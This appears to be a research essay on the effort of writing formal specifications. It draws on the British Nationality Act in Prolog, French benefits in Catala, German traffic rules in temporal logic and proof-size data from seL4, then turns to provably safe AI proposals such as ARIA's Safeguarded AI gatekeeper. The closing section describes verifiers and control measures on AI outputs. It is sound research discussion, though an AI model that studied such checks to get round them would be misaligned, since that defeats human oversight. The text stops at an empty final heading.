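The British Nationality Act 1981 defines who is a British citizen. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, describe how they translated most of it into rules for Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions. Slightly simplified, the rule for the Act's first clause is:

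- person x becomes a citizen on date d if x was born in the UK on d, the Act was in force on d, and on d at least one parent of x was a British citizen or settled in the UK.

Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into about 500 rules in July and August 1983, without expert legal help. She averaged roughly 250 rules a month. The pages she left out mostly amend or repeal other laws, define offences or give the minister discretion.

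Two person-months is very little for 50 pages of law, but it covers only the drafting. The group never intended to build a fully working system, and tried the rules on a limited number of real and imaginary people. Sadri also didn't have to decide what the vague terms mean. The Act does not define "good character", "reasonable excuse" or "sufficient knowledge of English", so the program assumes that these conditions hold and gives a qualified answer, for instance that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Where the Act lets the minister make an exception, one rule covers the ordinary case, and a second applies only if the minister has allowed the exception. This design is reasonable for a program that advises a person, but it leaves the most difficult decisions to that person.

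Writing the rules still exposed questions that the Act leaves open. The Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog treats a statement as false whenever it can't prove it. If a foundling's parents are unknown, a direct translation therefore concludes that neither parent qualifies and refuses citizenship, which is the opposite of what the Act provides. The group avoided this by having the program ask the user about the parents.

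They also had to choose the date on which a foundling becomes a citizen, and settled on the day the child was found, because the date of birth may be unknown. They noticed that if the parents turn up later and do not qualify, the grounds for the child's citizenship disappear. The Act has no provision for this, and its drafters apparently hadn't thought of it.

Sergot and colleagues found fewer ambiguities than they expected, and usually thought the intended meaning was easy to identify. But Sadri worked without a lawyer, so it is hard to know how often a court would have agreed with her reading.

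She had to change rules she had already written because of later sections of the Act. A child born outside marriage can become legitimate when the parents marry, so she had to change "x is a parent of y" to "x is a parent of y on date z" and edit every rule that mentioned parents. Once there were hundreds of rules, even a minor change could require major restructuring, as with seL4's invariants. The group saw no alternative to trial and error, because no proof can justify the specification itself.

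### French benefits, with a lawyer beside the programmer

An agency that pays benefits to millions of people can't give them all qualified answers. Merigoux (2022) notes in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* that computers applying the law cannot reason about it, so the programmer has to capture both its letter and its intent.

*Catala* (2021) presents a programming language that Merigoux and his colleagues designed for writing statutes as formal rules. In theory, lawyers in a French administration describe the rules and programmers then code them. Interviews with both groups showed that this division of labour was artificial. The lawyers' descriptions were often incomplete or ambiguous, so the programmers spent hours on the phone asking the lawyers what they meant.

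With Catala, a lawyer and a programmer work through the same document. According to OCaml's *package catala*, they first gather the laws, executive orders and earlier cases that bear on a benefit, then go through the text article by article and add the code for each passage beside it. The lawyer has to read the code but not write it. The designers tested this in a study with 18 law students who had never programmed. Working in pairs makes validation part of drafting, which should catch misreadings early, but it takes two people's time for every article.

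Housing benefit is hard to write as formal rules. Slides by Merigoux (2022) list six modes of calculation, four formulas, many exceptions and 80 pages of calculation rules published by the government. The family-benefits agency, CNAF, calculates the payments with a program called CRISTAL. *Rules, Computation and Politics* reports that the researchers had no access to CRISTAL's source code, so they wrote their own version from the law and met the ministry officials who draft that law.

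The researchers identified three kinds of choice that developers make without anyone noticing when they translate the law into code, which they call imprecision, simplification and invisibilisation. They also found that errors in the published legal texts are a normal part of the work, and that nobody in the administration has an overview of a whole area of law. The researchers could not read CRISTAL's code, so their study is better evidence of where programmers have to make choices than of which choices CNAF's programmers made.

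Merigoux (2023), in *Experience report*, describes the replica as a medium-sized program, but the published summary of his talk doesn't give its length or the hours it took. Later work included two completed proofs of concept, one with CNAF and one with the tax directorate, according to Université Paris-Saclay's 2026 announcement, *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award*.

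Income tax already had an official program. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko) reports that it was written in an in-house language from 1990 and depended on workarounds to keep up with recent changes in tax law. The researchers described the system's behaviour formally, built a new compiler from that description, and checked the results against the tax directorate's private tests. This is good evidence that the new compiler agrees with the old system, but not that either agrees with the statute.

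### Nine motorway rules and two dozen numbers

A self-driving car can't ask anyone what a rule means, so a formal traffic rule must give an answer in every situation. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues formalized nine rules for German motorways, drawing on the German Road Traffic Regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. For each rule, they first wrote a more exact version in plain language, which lawyers could assess, and then a formula. They do not report how long any of this took.

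The formulas use terms such as "in congestion", and most of these terms needed numbers. The paper lists 24 entries of what it calls user-defined parameters. Some describe vehicles or allow for measurement error, but others fix the meaning of words:

| Term | Meaning in the formal rules |
|---|---|
| Impeding the traffic flow | Driving at least 54 km/h below the highest permitted or suggested speed, with no slow vehicle ahead |
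| Only slightly faster than the lane to the left | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| Braking abruptly on an open road | Slowing by more than 2 m/s² |
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane, each at 10 km/h or less |
| Slow-moving traffic | The same, at 30 km/h or less |
| Wide enough for an emergency lane | At least 7 metres |

On an open road with a limit of 120 km/h, a car travelling at 70 km/h therefore obeys the rule against impeding traffic, and one at 65 km/h breaks it. Some of these values may come from court decisions, since the paper cites a legal commentary for several rules, but it doesn't give a source for each value.

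### The safe-distance rule, from sentence to formula

Under Section 4(1) of the German regulation, drivers must "as a rule" stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to be able to stop even if it "brakes suddenly", according to the English translation in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022).

Maierhofer and colleagues express this in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment", and O[0,3] means "at some moment in the last 3 seconds". With the names shortened, and with e for the driver's own car and o for another vehicle, the rule is:

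- G( o is ahead of e in the same lane ∧ ¬O[0,3](o begins to cut in) ⇒ gap > d )
- d = vₑ²/(2bₑ) − vₒ²/(2bₒ) + vₑt

Here vₑ and vₒ are the speeds of the two vehicles, bₑ and bₒ are how hard they can brake, and t is e's reaction time. The first term is e's braking distance, the second is o's braking distance, and the third is how far e travels before it starts to brake.

The sentence in the regulation leaves several things open that the formula has to settle:

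- "As a rule" allows for exceptions without listing them. The formula allows one, which gives a driver 3 seconds to restore the gap after another vehicle cuts in.
- "The vehicle in front" became every vehicle ahead that shares a lane with e and is within range of its sensors.
- "Brakes suddenly" became braking at 10.5 m/s².
- The ability to stop became braking at 10 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which is very short for a person but may suit a computer.

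If both vehicles are travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, then d = 38.6 − 36.7 + 8.3, or about 10 metres. Both braking values assume a good, dry road. The researchers say this rule also accounts for the weather, presumably through different values, but they list only one set.

Other papers use very different distances. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses values that roughly match a German rule of thumb that the safe distance in metres is half the speed in kilometres per hour, or about 50 metres at 100 km/h. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* interprets section 4(1) as requiring a gap of three seconds, or 83 metres at the same speed. The longest of the three distances is eight times the shortest, although all are meant to define a safe distance on German roads.

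### How often drivers broke the rules

Maierhofer and colleagues applied their rules to recordings, each several seconds long, of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways. Of these vehicles, 63 per cent kept the safe distance, 78 per cent kept to the speed limit, and 37 per cent obeyed all eight rules tested. The researchers used the shortest of the three definitions of safe distance, so either of the others would almost certainly have produced more violations. Three of the rules were never broken because the situations they cover, such as traffic jams and U-turns, did not occur.

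*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, a later paper by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, presents five rules for junctions, leaving out pedestrians, cyclists and signals given by police officers. The legal description of a stop sign requires drivers to stop and give way but doesn't specify how long they must stop. The formal rule requires them to stand still for 3 seconds, no more than a metre before the line.

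About 90 per cent of the recorded vehicles complied, but most of them never met a stop sign and so counted as compliant automatically. Of the drivers who did meet one, at least about 20 per cent must therefore have failed to comply. Some rolled slowly across the line, and others stopped on it or just past it.

These figures are hard to interpret because a violation might mean either that the driver broke the law or that the formula is stricter than the law. Arm's architects could settle such questions about their processors, but only a court could decide whether a driver who stopped for 2 seconds had obeyed the sign. Recordings can show that a formal rule differs from what people do, but matching their behaviour cannot be the standard because many people break the actual law.

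Existing formal rules also cover only part of the law. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), which formalised rules for dual carriageways, found no comprehensive formal set of traffic rules in the literature.

### Choices that courts and agencies already make

Vague terms are arguably not a special problem for formal rules. Judges already decide whether a driver kept a safe distance, and agencies already decide how to calculate a benefit, so whoever writes the formal version can adopt their decisions. This is a good reason to think that at least some vague law can be made precise. The motorway researchers took this approach when they consulted court decisions and legal commentary.

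However, a court decides a case after the event, on its particular facts, and only if somebody brings it, whereas a formula has to give a result for every case in advance. When Sadri translated the Nationality Act, there were no court rulings on it yet for her to adopt. Even where rulings exist, a judge can find that one driver was too close without setting a distance for everyone else. Maierhofer and colleagues suggest that traffic rules are imprecise because courts must be able to judge cases with little evidence. They argue that autonomous vehicles need this latitude less, because they record what happened around them. Good recordings would help a court measure the gap between two vehicles, but the court would still have to decide how large a gap was required.

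Agencies already use software to settle cases in advance, but the housing-benefit study found that developers had made some of the choices without anyone noticing. When a programmer simplifies a benefit rule, a claimant may never learn that there was a decision to challenge, whereas a court gives reasons for its ruling and the losing side can often appeal.

The reply also doesn't settle how much work it takes for the right people to make these choices. The junction researchers thank two legal experts at the University of Würzburg but don't report how much time the experts spent. Sadri's two months is the only labour figure any of these projects published with its rules, and it doesn't cover the decisions about good character and reasonable excuse.

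## Specification cost compared across projects

Few teams report how long their specification took to write, but many publish line counts. In a post, microkerneldude gathered counts for six verified systems, with help from researchers whose peer-reviewed paper the post criticises without naming. The systems include seL4; the CertiKOS kernel and the SeKVM hypervisor, whose developers verified C and assembly code in Coq; and Ironclad, whose developers used Dafny. The other two, which the post calls XXX and YYY, are written in Rust.

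The table combines these counts with figures for CompCert, Arm, Amazon and the legal projects. Sizes are in thousands of lines unless marked otherwise, and a dash means the comparison doesn't apply.

| Project | Code | Specification | Proof | Specification ÷ code | Time to draft the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 58% | 4 person-months |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 22% | unknown |
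| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 45% | unknown |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 50% | unknown |
| XXX | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 120% | unknown |
| YYY | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 50% | unknown |
| CompCert, early version | 5.9 | 4.2 | 31.9 | 71% | part of 3 person-years |
| Arm's processor description | – | over 50 | – | – | part of a five-year effort |
| DynamoDB replication model | – | 0.9 | – | – | about 2 weeks |
| British Nationality Act | – | 500 rules | – | – | 2 person-months |
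| German motorway rules | – | 9 rules | – | – | unknown |

### Why the ratios differ

In the seven projects with all three counts, the specification is typically about half as long as the code, but the ratio ranges from 22 to 120 per cent. Some of this variation comes from how complete the specifications are. IronFleet's specification could have required the server to count each request only once. That would have lengthened the specification without changing the code, which already discarded duplicates. A specification with a low ratio may therefore be concise or incomplete, and the line counts alone cannot distinguish the two.

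Notation also affects these percentages. The fair comparison with CompCert's 71 per cent is seL4's 33 per cent, for which both texts are in Isabelle. In *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues cite an earlier count of the libraries that come with four theorem provers. Definitions made up 1.4 per cent of the text in one library and 10 per cent in another. The libraries cover different material, so differences in language account for only part of the gap.

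People also draw the line between specification and proof in different places. Leroy's breakdown of CompCert classes 76 per cent of the text as proof. Blanchette and colleagues class only 44 per cent of the same compiler as proof and put another 21 per cent under lemma statements and "supporting definitions". A similar choice might explain why CertiKOS has the shortest specification of the three hand-verified systems in microkerneldude's list but far more proof than its length would suggest. Its developers may have described the system at several levels, then counted only the top level as specification and the others as proof. microkerneldude finds the amount of proof surprising but does not explain it.

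The largest differences between projects come from what each team leaves out of its specification. The seL4 theorem assumes that the hardware behaves as a short model describes. Arm needed more than 50,000 lines to describe its processors in full. Adding those lines to seL4's specification would make it more than six times as long as the kernel's code. A kernel proof would need only some of those lines, but the 2026 cache fault shows that seL4's proof needed a more detailed hardware model.

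### The missing drafting times

The last column has many gaps partly because teams do not record specification as separate work. Slides from NICTA (2010), the research organisation where the seL4 team worked, have separate entries for the design, the first C version, testing, verification and the frameworks, but none for the specification.

UCLA Secure Unix, one of the first serious attempts to verify an operating-system kernel, has only a combined figure for specification and proof. By the time the project ended, in the late 1970s or soon after, its team had spent 5 person-years and finished 90 per cent of the specification and 20 per cent of the proofs. Even if all 5 person-years had gone into the specification, the complete specification would have taken less than 6. If the first 20 per cent of the proofs took half of the 5 person-years, the rest would have taken another 10 at the same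 rate. The team concluded that reasoning about invariants dominated the proof effort, and the seL4 team found the same three decades later.

### Can anyone estimate the effort in advance?

At the start of a project, a manager usually has only an informal description of what the system should do. Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013), in *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing*, tested whether such a description predicts how long the formal specifications and code will be. For each function in seL4's interface, they counted COSMIC function points, an international standard measure of software size based on a program's requirements. seL4 has no requirements document, so they used its user manual. They then counted the lines of the two specifications and the C code that each function uses.

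Klein and colleagues report that the length of the C code correlated strongly with the length of the abstract specification (0.92) and of the executable specification (0.95). Function points correlated only weakly with the length of the C code (0.19), the abstract specification (0.31) and the executable specification (0.15), and none of these three correlations was statistically significant.

The close match between specification and code is expected because the programmers wrote the C code from the executable design. A long routine shared by several functions is also counted more than once in every text, which probably raises the correlations. The failure of function points matters more to anyone budgeting for a specification, although the evidence comes from one system and relies on a manual, which is an imperfect substitute for requirements. The team could not have predicted the specification's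 length by counting what the kernel offers its users. They could have estimated it from finished code, but a team that writes the specification first has no code to measure.

The length of a finished specification or proof is a fairly good guide to the effort it took. Staples and colleagues found in 2014 that effort grew in proportion to size across nine projects, which Klein and colleagues describe as six proofs and three specifications. Size accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in effort between projects. Because the sample included specifications, it gives some support to estimating their effort from a fixed number of lines per month, but three are too few to establish a separate rate for specifications.

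### Proof grows faster than the statement

Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) asked in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* how the length of a proof depends on what it proves. They analysed 15,018 lemmas (separately proved statements), whose proofs total about 215,000 lines. The lemmas came from four parts of the seL4 verification and from two other large Isabelle projects, one about a language similar to Java and one about programs that solve logical formulas.

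Matichuk (2018), in *Automation for Proof Engineering*, defines the two measures as follows:

- The size of a statement is the number of different definitions needed to write it, including the definitions that those definitions use.
- The size of a proof is the number of lines needed to state and prove the lemma, including every other lemma from the same project on which it relies.

For example, suppose a lemma mentions E, the definition of E uses B and C, and the definition of C uses A and B. Leaving aside the logical symbols, the statement has size 4, because B counts only once.

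In each project, the researchers fitted the formula

- proof size = a·x² + b·x + c,

where x is the size of the statement. Straight lines and exponential curves fitted much worse, and adding a cubic term barely helped. On the plain measure, the formula explained between 15 and 85 per cent of the variation. The worst fit was for seL4's confidentiality proof, where many lemmas mention the whole abstract specification but prove something so general that its details don't matter. When the researchers ignored definitions that a proof never used, the range rose to between 69 and 94 per cent. However, nobody can make this correction until the proof is finished, so the better fit helps to explain past effort but cannot predict future effort.

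Matichuk suggests a reason why proof size grows quadratically. If a team has to show that n properties hold across k lines of code, the proof needs about n × k lines. Larger systems usually have more properties as well as more code, so n and k grow together. The seL4 team saw this when it extended the kernel.

The formula's coefficients vary widely, even between projects on the same kernel. For a statement of size 900, the fitted formula gives about 31,000 lines of proof in seL4's invariants project and about 4,100 in its access-control project. Much of this difference probably comes from reuse, because the access-control proofs could rely on the finished invariants and Matichuk's measure excludes lemmas from other projects.

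Blanchette and colleagues repeated the analysis on the Archive of Formal Proofs, an online library that then held 215 Isabelle projects. The formula explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in about 50 of them, mostly projects about software. Even among the best fits, the coefficient a ranged from 0.07 to 21.29. In one project about a formal language, nearly every lemma had the same size because each one mentioned the language's semantics, and the definition of the semantics accounted for most of that size. They conclude that this measure of a statement's size cannot by itself predict the length of its proof.

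### The case against proof-to-code ratios

The paper that prompted microkerneldude's post compared systems by lines of proof per line of code. It gave 20 for seL4, 15 for CertiKOS, 7 for SeKVM, 5 for Ironclad, 10 for XXX and 7.5 for YYY. By this measure, verification seems to have become several times more efficient since seL4.

microkerneldude argues that they show very little. A more complete specification needs more proof for the same code, as the sorting example demonstrated. The amount of code can also change while the specification stays the same, because there are many sorting algorithms and some take far more lines than others. A longer program could therefore have a lower ratio without being any easier to verify.

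seL4's own history supports this argument. Trustworthy Systems counts about 200,000 lines of proof in 2009 and 500,000 in 2015, and Klein and colleagues report more than 600,000 in 2017. The kernel's C code had grown only to about 10,000 lines. The ratio had therefore risen from 23 to about 60, largely because the team had proved more about the kernel and about software that runs on it. By the paper's measure, the team would have become much less efficient.

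Another objection is that the ratio of proof to specification is a fair comparison only if the two grow in proportion. If proof grows with the square of the specification, a larger system will have a higher ratio even when its verifiers work just as efficiently. seL4 has 34 lines of proof for each line of specification and SeKVM has 14, which makes seL4 look more than twice as laborious. Dividing the length of the proof by the square of the specification's length, with both in thousands of lines, gives 6.9 for seL4 and 8.3 for SeKVM, which makes seL4 look slightly less laborious.

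This is a convincing reason to distrust simple ratios, but it does not show that the square is a better basis for comparison. On that measure, CertiKOS scores 48, about six or seven times as much as the other two, and nobody has explained why. The square law comes from lemmas in one prover, and the comparison covers only six systems. microkerneldude, whose post defends seL4's record, acknowledges both limits. Line counts are also not very stable, as YYY's ratio was 7.5 in the paper but is about 2.3 with the updated counts.

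The systems verified with automatic provers needed less proof. Dividing proof size by the square of specification size gives 2.7 for Ironclad and 2.1 for YYY, about a third of the figures for seL4 and SeKVM. microkerneldude estimates a fivefold saving from curves drawn by eye, but adds that automatic provers can handle only much simpler specifications. Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 14 experienced Dafny users about large projects, write that such tools are still rare in practice because of the effort they require.

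Automation mainly shortens the proof. Ironclad has about nine lines of proof for each line of specification, so specification is a larger share of the whole than in seL4.

### A specification ten times as long

These findings suggest a rough calculation for a specification of 49,000 lines, ten times as long as seL4's and about as long as Arm's pseudocode. At seL4's rate of 1,225 lines a month, drafting it would take 40 person-months. The seL4 proof took 11 person-years, so the effort of proving that a system meets the longer specification would be:

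- 10² × 11 = 1,100 person-years, if effort grows with the square of the specification's length;
- 10 × 11 = 110 person-years, if the system divides into ten independent parts, each the size of seL4.

The second result is an example of microkerneldude's argument for modularity, or building a system from largely independent parts. If verifying a specification of length S takes effort V = cS², then verifying each of k equal parts takes c(S/k)² = V/k², and verifying all k parts takes V/k.

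Expanding the square shows where the saving comes from. If the ten parts have lengths s₁ to s₁₀, then

- (s₁ + … + s₁₀)² = (s₁² + … + s₁₀²) + 2(s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + … + s₉s₁₀).

The first bracket is the work on each part alone, which totals 110 person-years. The second is the work on the 45 pairs of parts, at 22 person-years each, or 990 in total. If the parts are independent, none of the pairs needs any work. The total rises from 110 to 308 person-years if nine of the pairs interact.

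Dividing a system also creates work, because each part needs a description of what it expects from the others. If this makes every part's specification 20 per cent longer, the 110 person-years become 158. Somebody must then prove that the parts together satisfy the overall specification. microkerneldude doubts that seL4 could be divided this way at all, since almost everything in the kernel depends on everything else. All the supposedly simpler or more modular alternatives the blogger has seen gave up some generality or speed.

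These totals are not forecasts. The calculation applies the square law to whole systems, with size measured in lines, but Matichuk and colleagues measured the law on single lemmas, with size measured in definitions. The largest statement in their study needed fewer than 2,400 definitions on the plain measure, so the calculation also goes far beyond the data. Klein and colleagues warn that the three studies measured different things and that nobody has yet shown how the measures relate. The totals also depend on the starting figure, and they fall to 600 and 60 if it is the 6 person-years that Klein expected for a second kernel.

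Matichuk similarly extrapolates that verifying 100,000 lines of code would probably take tens of millions of lines of proof. He uses this to argue for better automation, and shows that reusable proof procedures can considerably shorten some seL4 proofs. Such procedures reduce the work in each step, but the total work may still grow with the square of the code size unless they also reduce the number of combinations of property and code to check.

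The estimate of 40 person-months for drafting is also doubtful, and probably too low. It assumes that a long specification takes no more time per line than a short one, which none of the three studies tested. It also excludes revision. Making ten times seL4's roughly 300 changes, at one working day each, would add about 140 person-months. Some changes would take longer because more invariants would depend on each definition.

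### What the drafting times have in common

The people with the shortest drafting times already knew most of what they had to write down. Rath had designed the DynamoDB replication himself, and the seL4 verifiers worked beside the kernel's designers. Sadri worked from the text of an Act and did not have to decide what "good character" meant. The published times therefore mostly measure the work of writing a specification precisely and leave out much of the work of deciding what it should say.

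Agreement about the requirements made some of those decisions easy. Everyone at Amazon wanted the database to keep its data, and Arm's architects had the authority to settle any dispute about their processors. Researchers formalising traffic law had neither that agreement nor that authority, and they chose very different distances for the same rule. A short drafting time may therefore mean that people agreed on the requirements or that the author left the disputed terms undefined.

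Size does not explain the drafting times well. seL4's capDL description took longer to write than the more detailed abstract specification reportedly did. The WPA2 researchers spent much of their 12 person-months working out what the standard meant.

The projects also differed in what they could test their specifications against. Reid's group and AWS could use existing tests or software, whereas the seL4 team found most of the errors in its specification through the proof. NICTA's slides divide the 460 bugs found in seL4 into 160 in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. The specification figure is half of the 300 changes to the abstract specification, so it may be an estimate from that total rather than a separate count. If it is right, the draft specification had about one error for every 33 lines.

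Reid's check of the Arm M-class specification found about one error for every 800 lines, but that text had already been through years of review and thousands of test programs, so the seL4 figure is a better guide for a new specification. At the seL4 rate, a 49,000-line draft would contain about 1,500 errors, and a team that stopped before the proof would leave many of them in place.

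## What provable-safety proposals would have to specify

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. All three would have to exist before anyone could prove a system safe, and the paper discusses how people might build each one.

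### The three components and their levels

The verifier stands between the AI system and the world, and an output takes effect only if the verifier approves it. In simplified form, the verifier has to establish that:

- for every w in W, P_w(A violates φ) ≤ p.

Here A is the AI system, φ is the safety specification and p is the highest acceptable risk. W is the world model, written as a set because it may allow the world to respond in several ways. Somebody has to write W and φ and choose p, and Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave the choice of p to collective deliberation. W must cover every future effect that matters to φ.

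Some requirements can be verified without a world model. Whether a list is in order depends only on the list, so a sorting function can meet its specification whatever happens outside the computer. But a rule against harming people concerns the consequences of an output, which the verifier can't assess without a description of how the world reacts.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

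| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A pool of human judges assesses the system |
| 2 | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express |
| 4 | Formal logic, with neural networks supplying the meaning of some human concepts |
| 5 | Parts that AI systems write and people audit |
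| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties that take substantial effort to express |
| 7 | A complete account of everything people might want, in every context |

Amazon's rule that a database must never lose committed data and the nine German motorway rules both belong at level 3. seL4's abstract specification is comprehensive enough for level 6, but it covers only a kernel. None of the projects with published labour figures attempted anything like level 7, so none of those figures apply to it directly.

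The scale for world models starts with no model and rises through black-box simulators, learned models that people can partly test, models that experts have fully audited, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. The top level again uses no model, because the specification holds in every possible world, as a specification for sorting does. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people may be unable to write an accurate enough model by hand when an AI system deals directly with human users or the world economy. Machine learning would then have to produce the model.

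The scale for verifiers runs from no guarantee, through various kinds of testing, to a proof short enough for people to read. A strong guarantee needs at least a known limit on how much the verifier has left unchecked.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's compliant hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) would start with the hardware. As Dalrymple and colleagues summarise the proposal, basic components such as sensors, memory and processors would come with physics-based proofs that they meet their specifications and reveal any tampering. Engineers would then combine these components into larger systems, whose proofs would rely on the proofs about their parts. One reason to start with hardware is that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting its physical properties.

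Tegmark and Omohundro would also replace neural networks, or important parts of them, with conventional software that AI systems write or extract from trained networks. People would still need to understand the specification, but not the software or its proof, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check the proof.

Their early targets include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues think such devices need no complex specification. This is plausible for the login rule, but the DNA synthesiser shows how much depends on the wording. If L is a list of forbidden sequences, one possible rule is:

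- the machine makes a sequence x only if no member of L occurs in x.

Engineers could test this rule thoroughly, but it permits any dangerous sequence that nobody has listed. Dalrymple and colleagues also give a broader version, which rejects sequences that could be used to produce pathogens or toxic chemicals. This version applies to the same machine but needs a world model that relates molecular structure to disease.

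### What ARIA funded and what it changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on the Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, the original aims were to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

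Much of the early funding went into ways of writing specifications. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, which together are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertised another £14.2 million for supporting software. ARIA also funded six teams to study how specifications could reflect social values. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams worked on quantitative guarantees in the applications part of the programme. ARIA had suggested energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as possible domains.

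In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled an £18 million grant for specialised machine-learning research because frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the money into tools. It later dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

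The difficulty of writing the specifications is not among these explanations, so the change is not evidence that a power grid proved too hard to specify. It does mean that the programme will probably produce less evidence about physical domains than originally planned.

As of late 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page said the programme was still building and testing the toolkit. ARIA had awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, with targets ranging from software that contains AI agents to code on Android devices. Another team had interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. The page did not list a finished safety specification for a supply chain, a clinical trial or a power grid.

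### A bounded target: who may connect to whom

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity proposals, includes a sketch of a specification for a network built on WireGuard, a protocol that encrypts traffic between devices. The target is the control plane, the software that tells each device which others it may connect to. A simplified version of the main invariant is:

- in every reachable state, if device a can see device b, then both are enrolled and the policy allows a to reach b.

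Enrolment, key changes, policy changes and revocation must all preserve the specified property. The closest past case is seL4's proof of integrity and authority confinement, which also took a policy as given and showed that the system enforced it.

The people writing this specification would still have to decide when a revocation takes effect. Suppose an administrator removes device a while device b is offline. Device b still holds the old settings, so no control plane can guarantee that every device immediately respects the new policy. The specification could instead refer to the settings the control plane has most recently issued, or require old settings to expire after a fixed time, but these choices would protect users differently.

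Engineers can check such a specification against the behaviour of similar products, which are widely used although nobody has formally verified them. ARIA also plans to pay an independent team to attack each system, because the specification may be incomplete and the description of the attacker may omit real methods of attack. The proof would assume that the encryption works and that the right people receive the right identities.

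ARIA gives each funded team, typically two to four people, six weeks to build and verify a component, followed by a week of attacks and a week of review. That allows about 3 to 5.5 person-months for specification, code and proof together, which is tight given that drafting seL4's abstract specification alone took 4 person-months. The plan makes sense only if AI does most of the proof work. Specification could then account for a much larger share of the human effort than it did for seL4.

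### An operating domain: balancing a power grid

Power grids combine features of several past cases. Engineers already operate and simulate them, so there is something to compare a model with, as there was at Arm. But a formal rule also needs numbers that somebody must choose, as the motorway rules did. One requirement might be:

- P(the frequency leaves the range 50 ± δ hertz within time T) ≤ p.

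Experts could probably agree on δ. But a controller could satisfy this rule by disconnecting customers whenever demand rose, so the specification also needs a clause about keeping them supplied. The specification must also set who loses supply first when there isn't enough power for everyone, and that can't be decided on engineering grounds alone.

Ammann suggests that a specification could limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. For a power grid, "doing nothing" could mean keeping the present control system running. It could also mean leaving every generator at its last setting, in which case almost any working controller would look safe by comparison.

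The world model would have to cover generators, lines, weather, faults and the behaviour of electricity buyers and sellers. Historical records help, but major blackouts are rare, so the records contain few examples of the conditions that matter most. Introducing the controller may also change how people behave. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them, which would undermine a safety estimate based on earlier driving.

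Ammann doubts that anyone could find a direct proof that a neural network keeps a grid stable. An alternative is to search for a certificate such as a Lyapunov function. This is a function V that is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else, and that satisfies:

- V(x′) < V(x) for every step from a state x to a state x′ that the model allows, except at the desired state.

Under suitable conditions, the system must then move towards the desired state. An AI system can do the difficult search for V, and a small trusted program can check the result. This might greatly reduce the proof work, but someone would still have to choose the desired state and justify the model.

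### "No serious harm" in the open world

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a rule that an AI system should never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. This rule needs formal definitions of harm and causation. They note that theoretical proposals exist for both, but admit that neither is easy to define in general. For a chatbot that gives advice, the world model would have to be very detailed, because whether the advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person and the circumstances. They consider forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network.

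Even with perfect information, the definitions can conflict. Suppose a medicine prevents death in 100 of every 10,000 patients and causes a fatal reaction in one. The rule above forbids a chatbot from recommending it, because the advice may plausibly kill someone. A rule that compares expected deaths with and without the medicine permits the recommendation, because 99 fewer people die per 10,000 patients. A programmer who knew the probabilities could write either rule in a few lines, but could not prove which one people ought to want.

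The closest precedents are the formal versions of the nationality law and the traffic rules, which either left vague terms undefined or gave them disputed meanings. A safety specification for general use would have the same problem with far more terms. Its writers could check it against human judgements about particular examples, but people disagree about some of those, and a capable AI system may create situations that nobody has judged.

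Dalrymple and colleagues also sketch specifications for household robots, which must ensure that no harm comes to humans, and for a climate-management system, which must keep the climate and the ecosystem healthy. Someone would still have to do the hard work of defining these phrases.

### Dickson's objections and the published response

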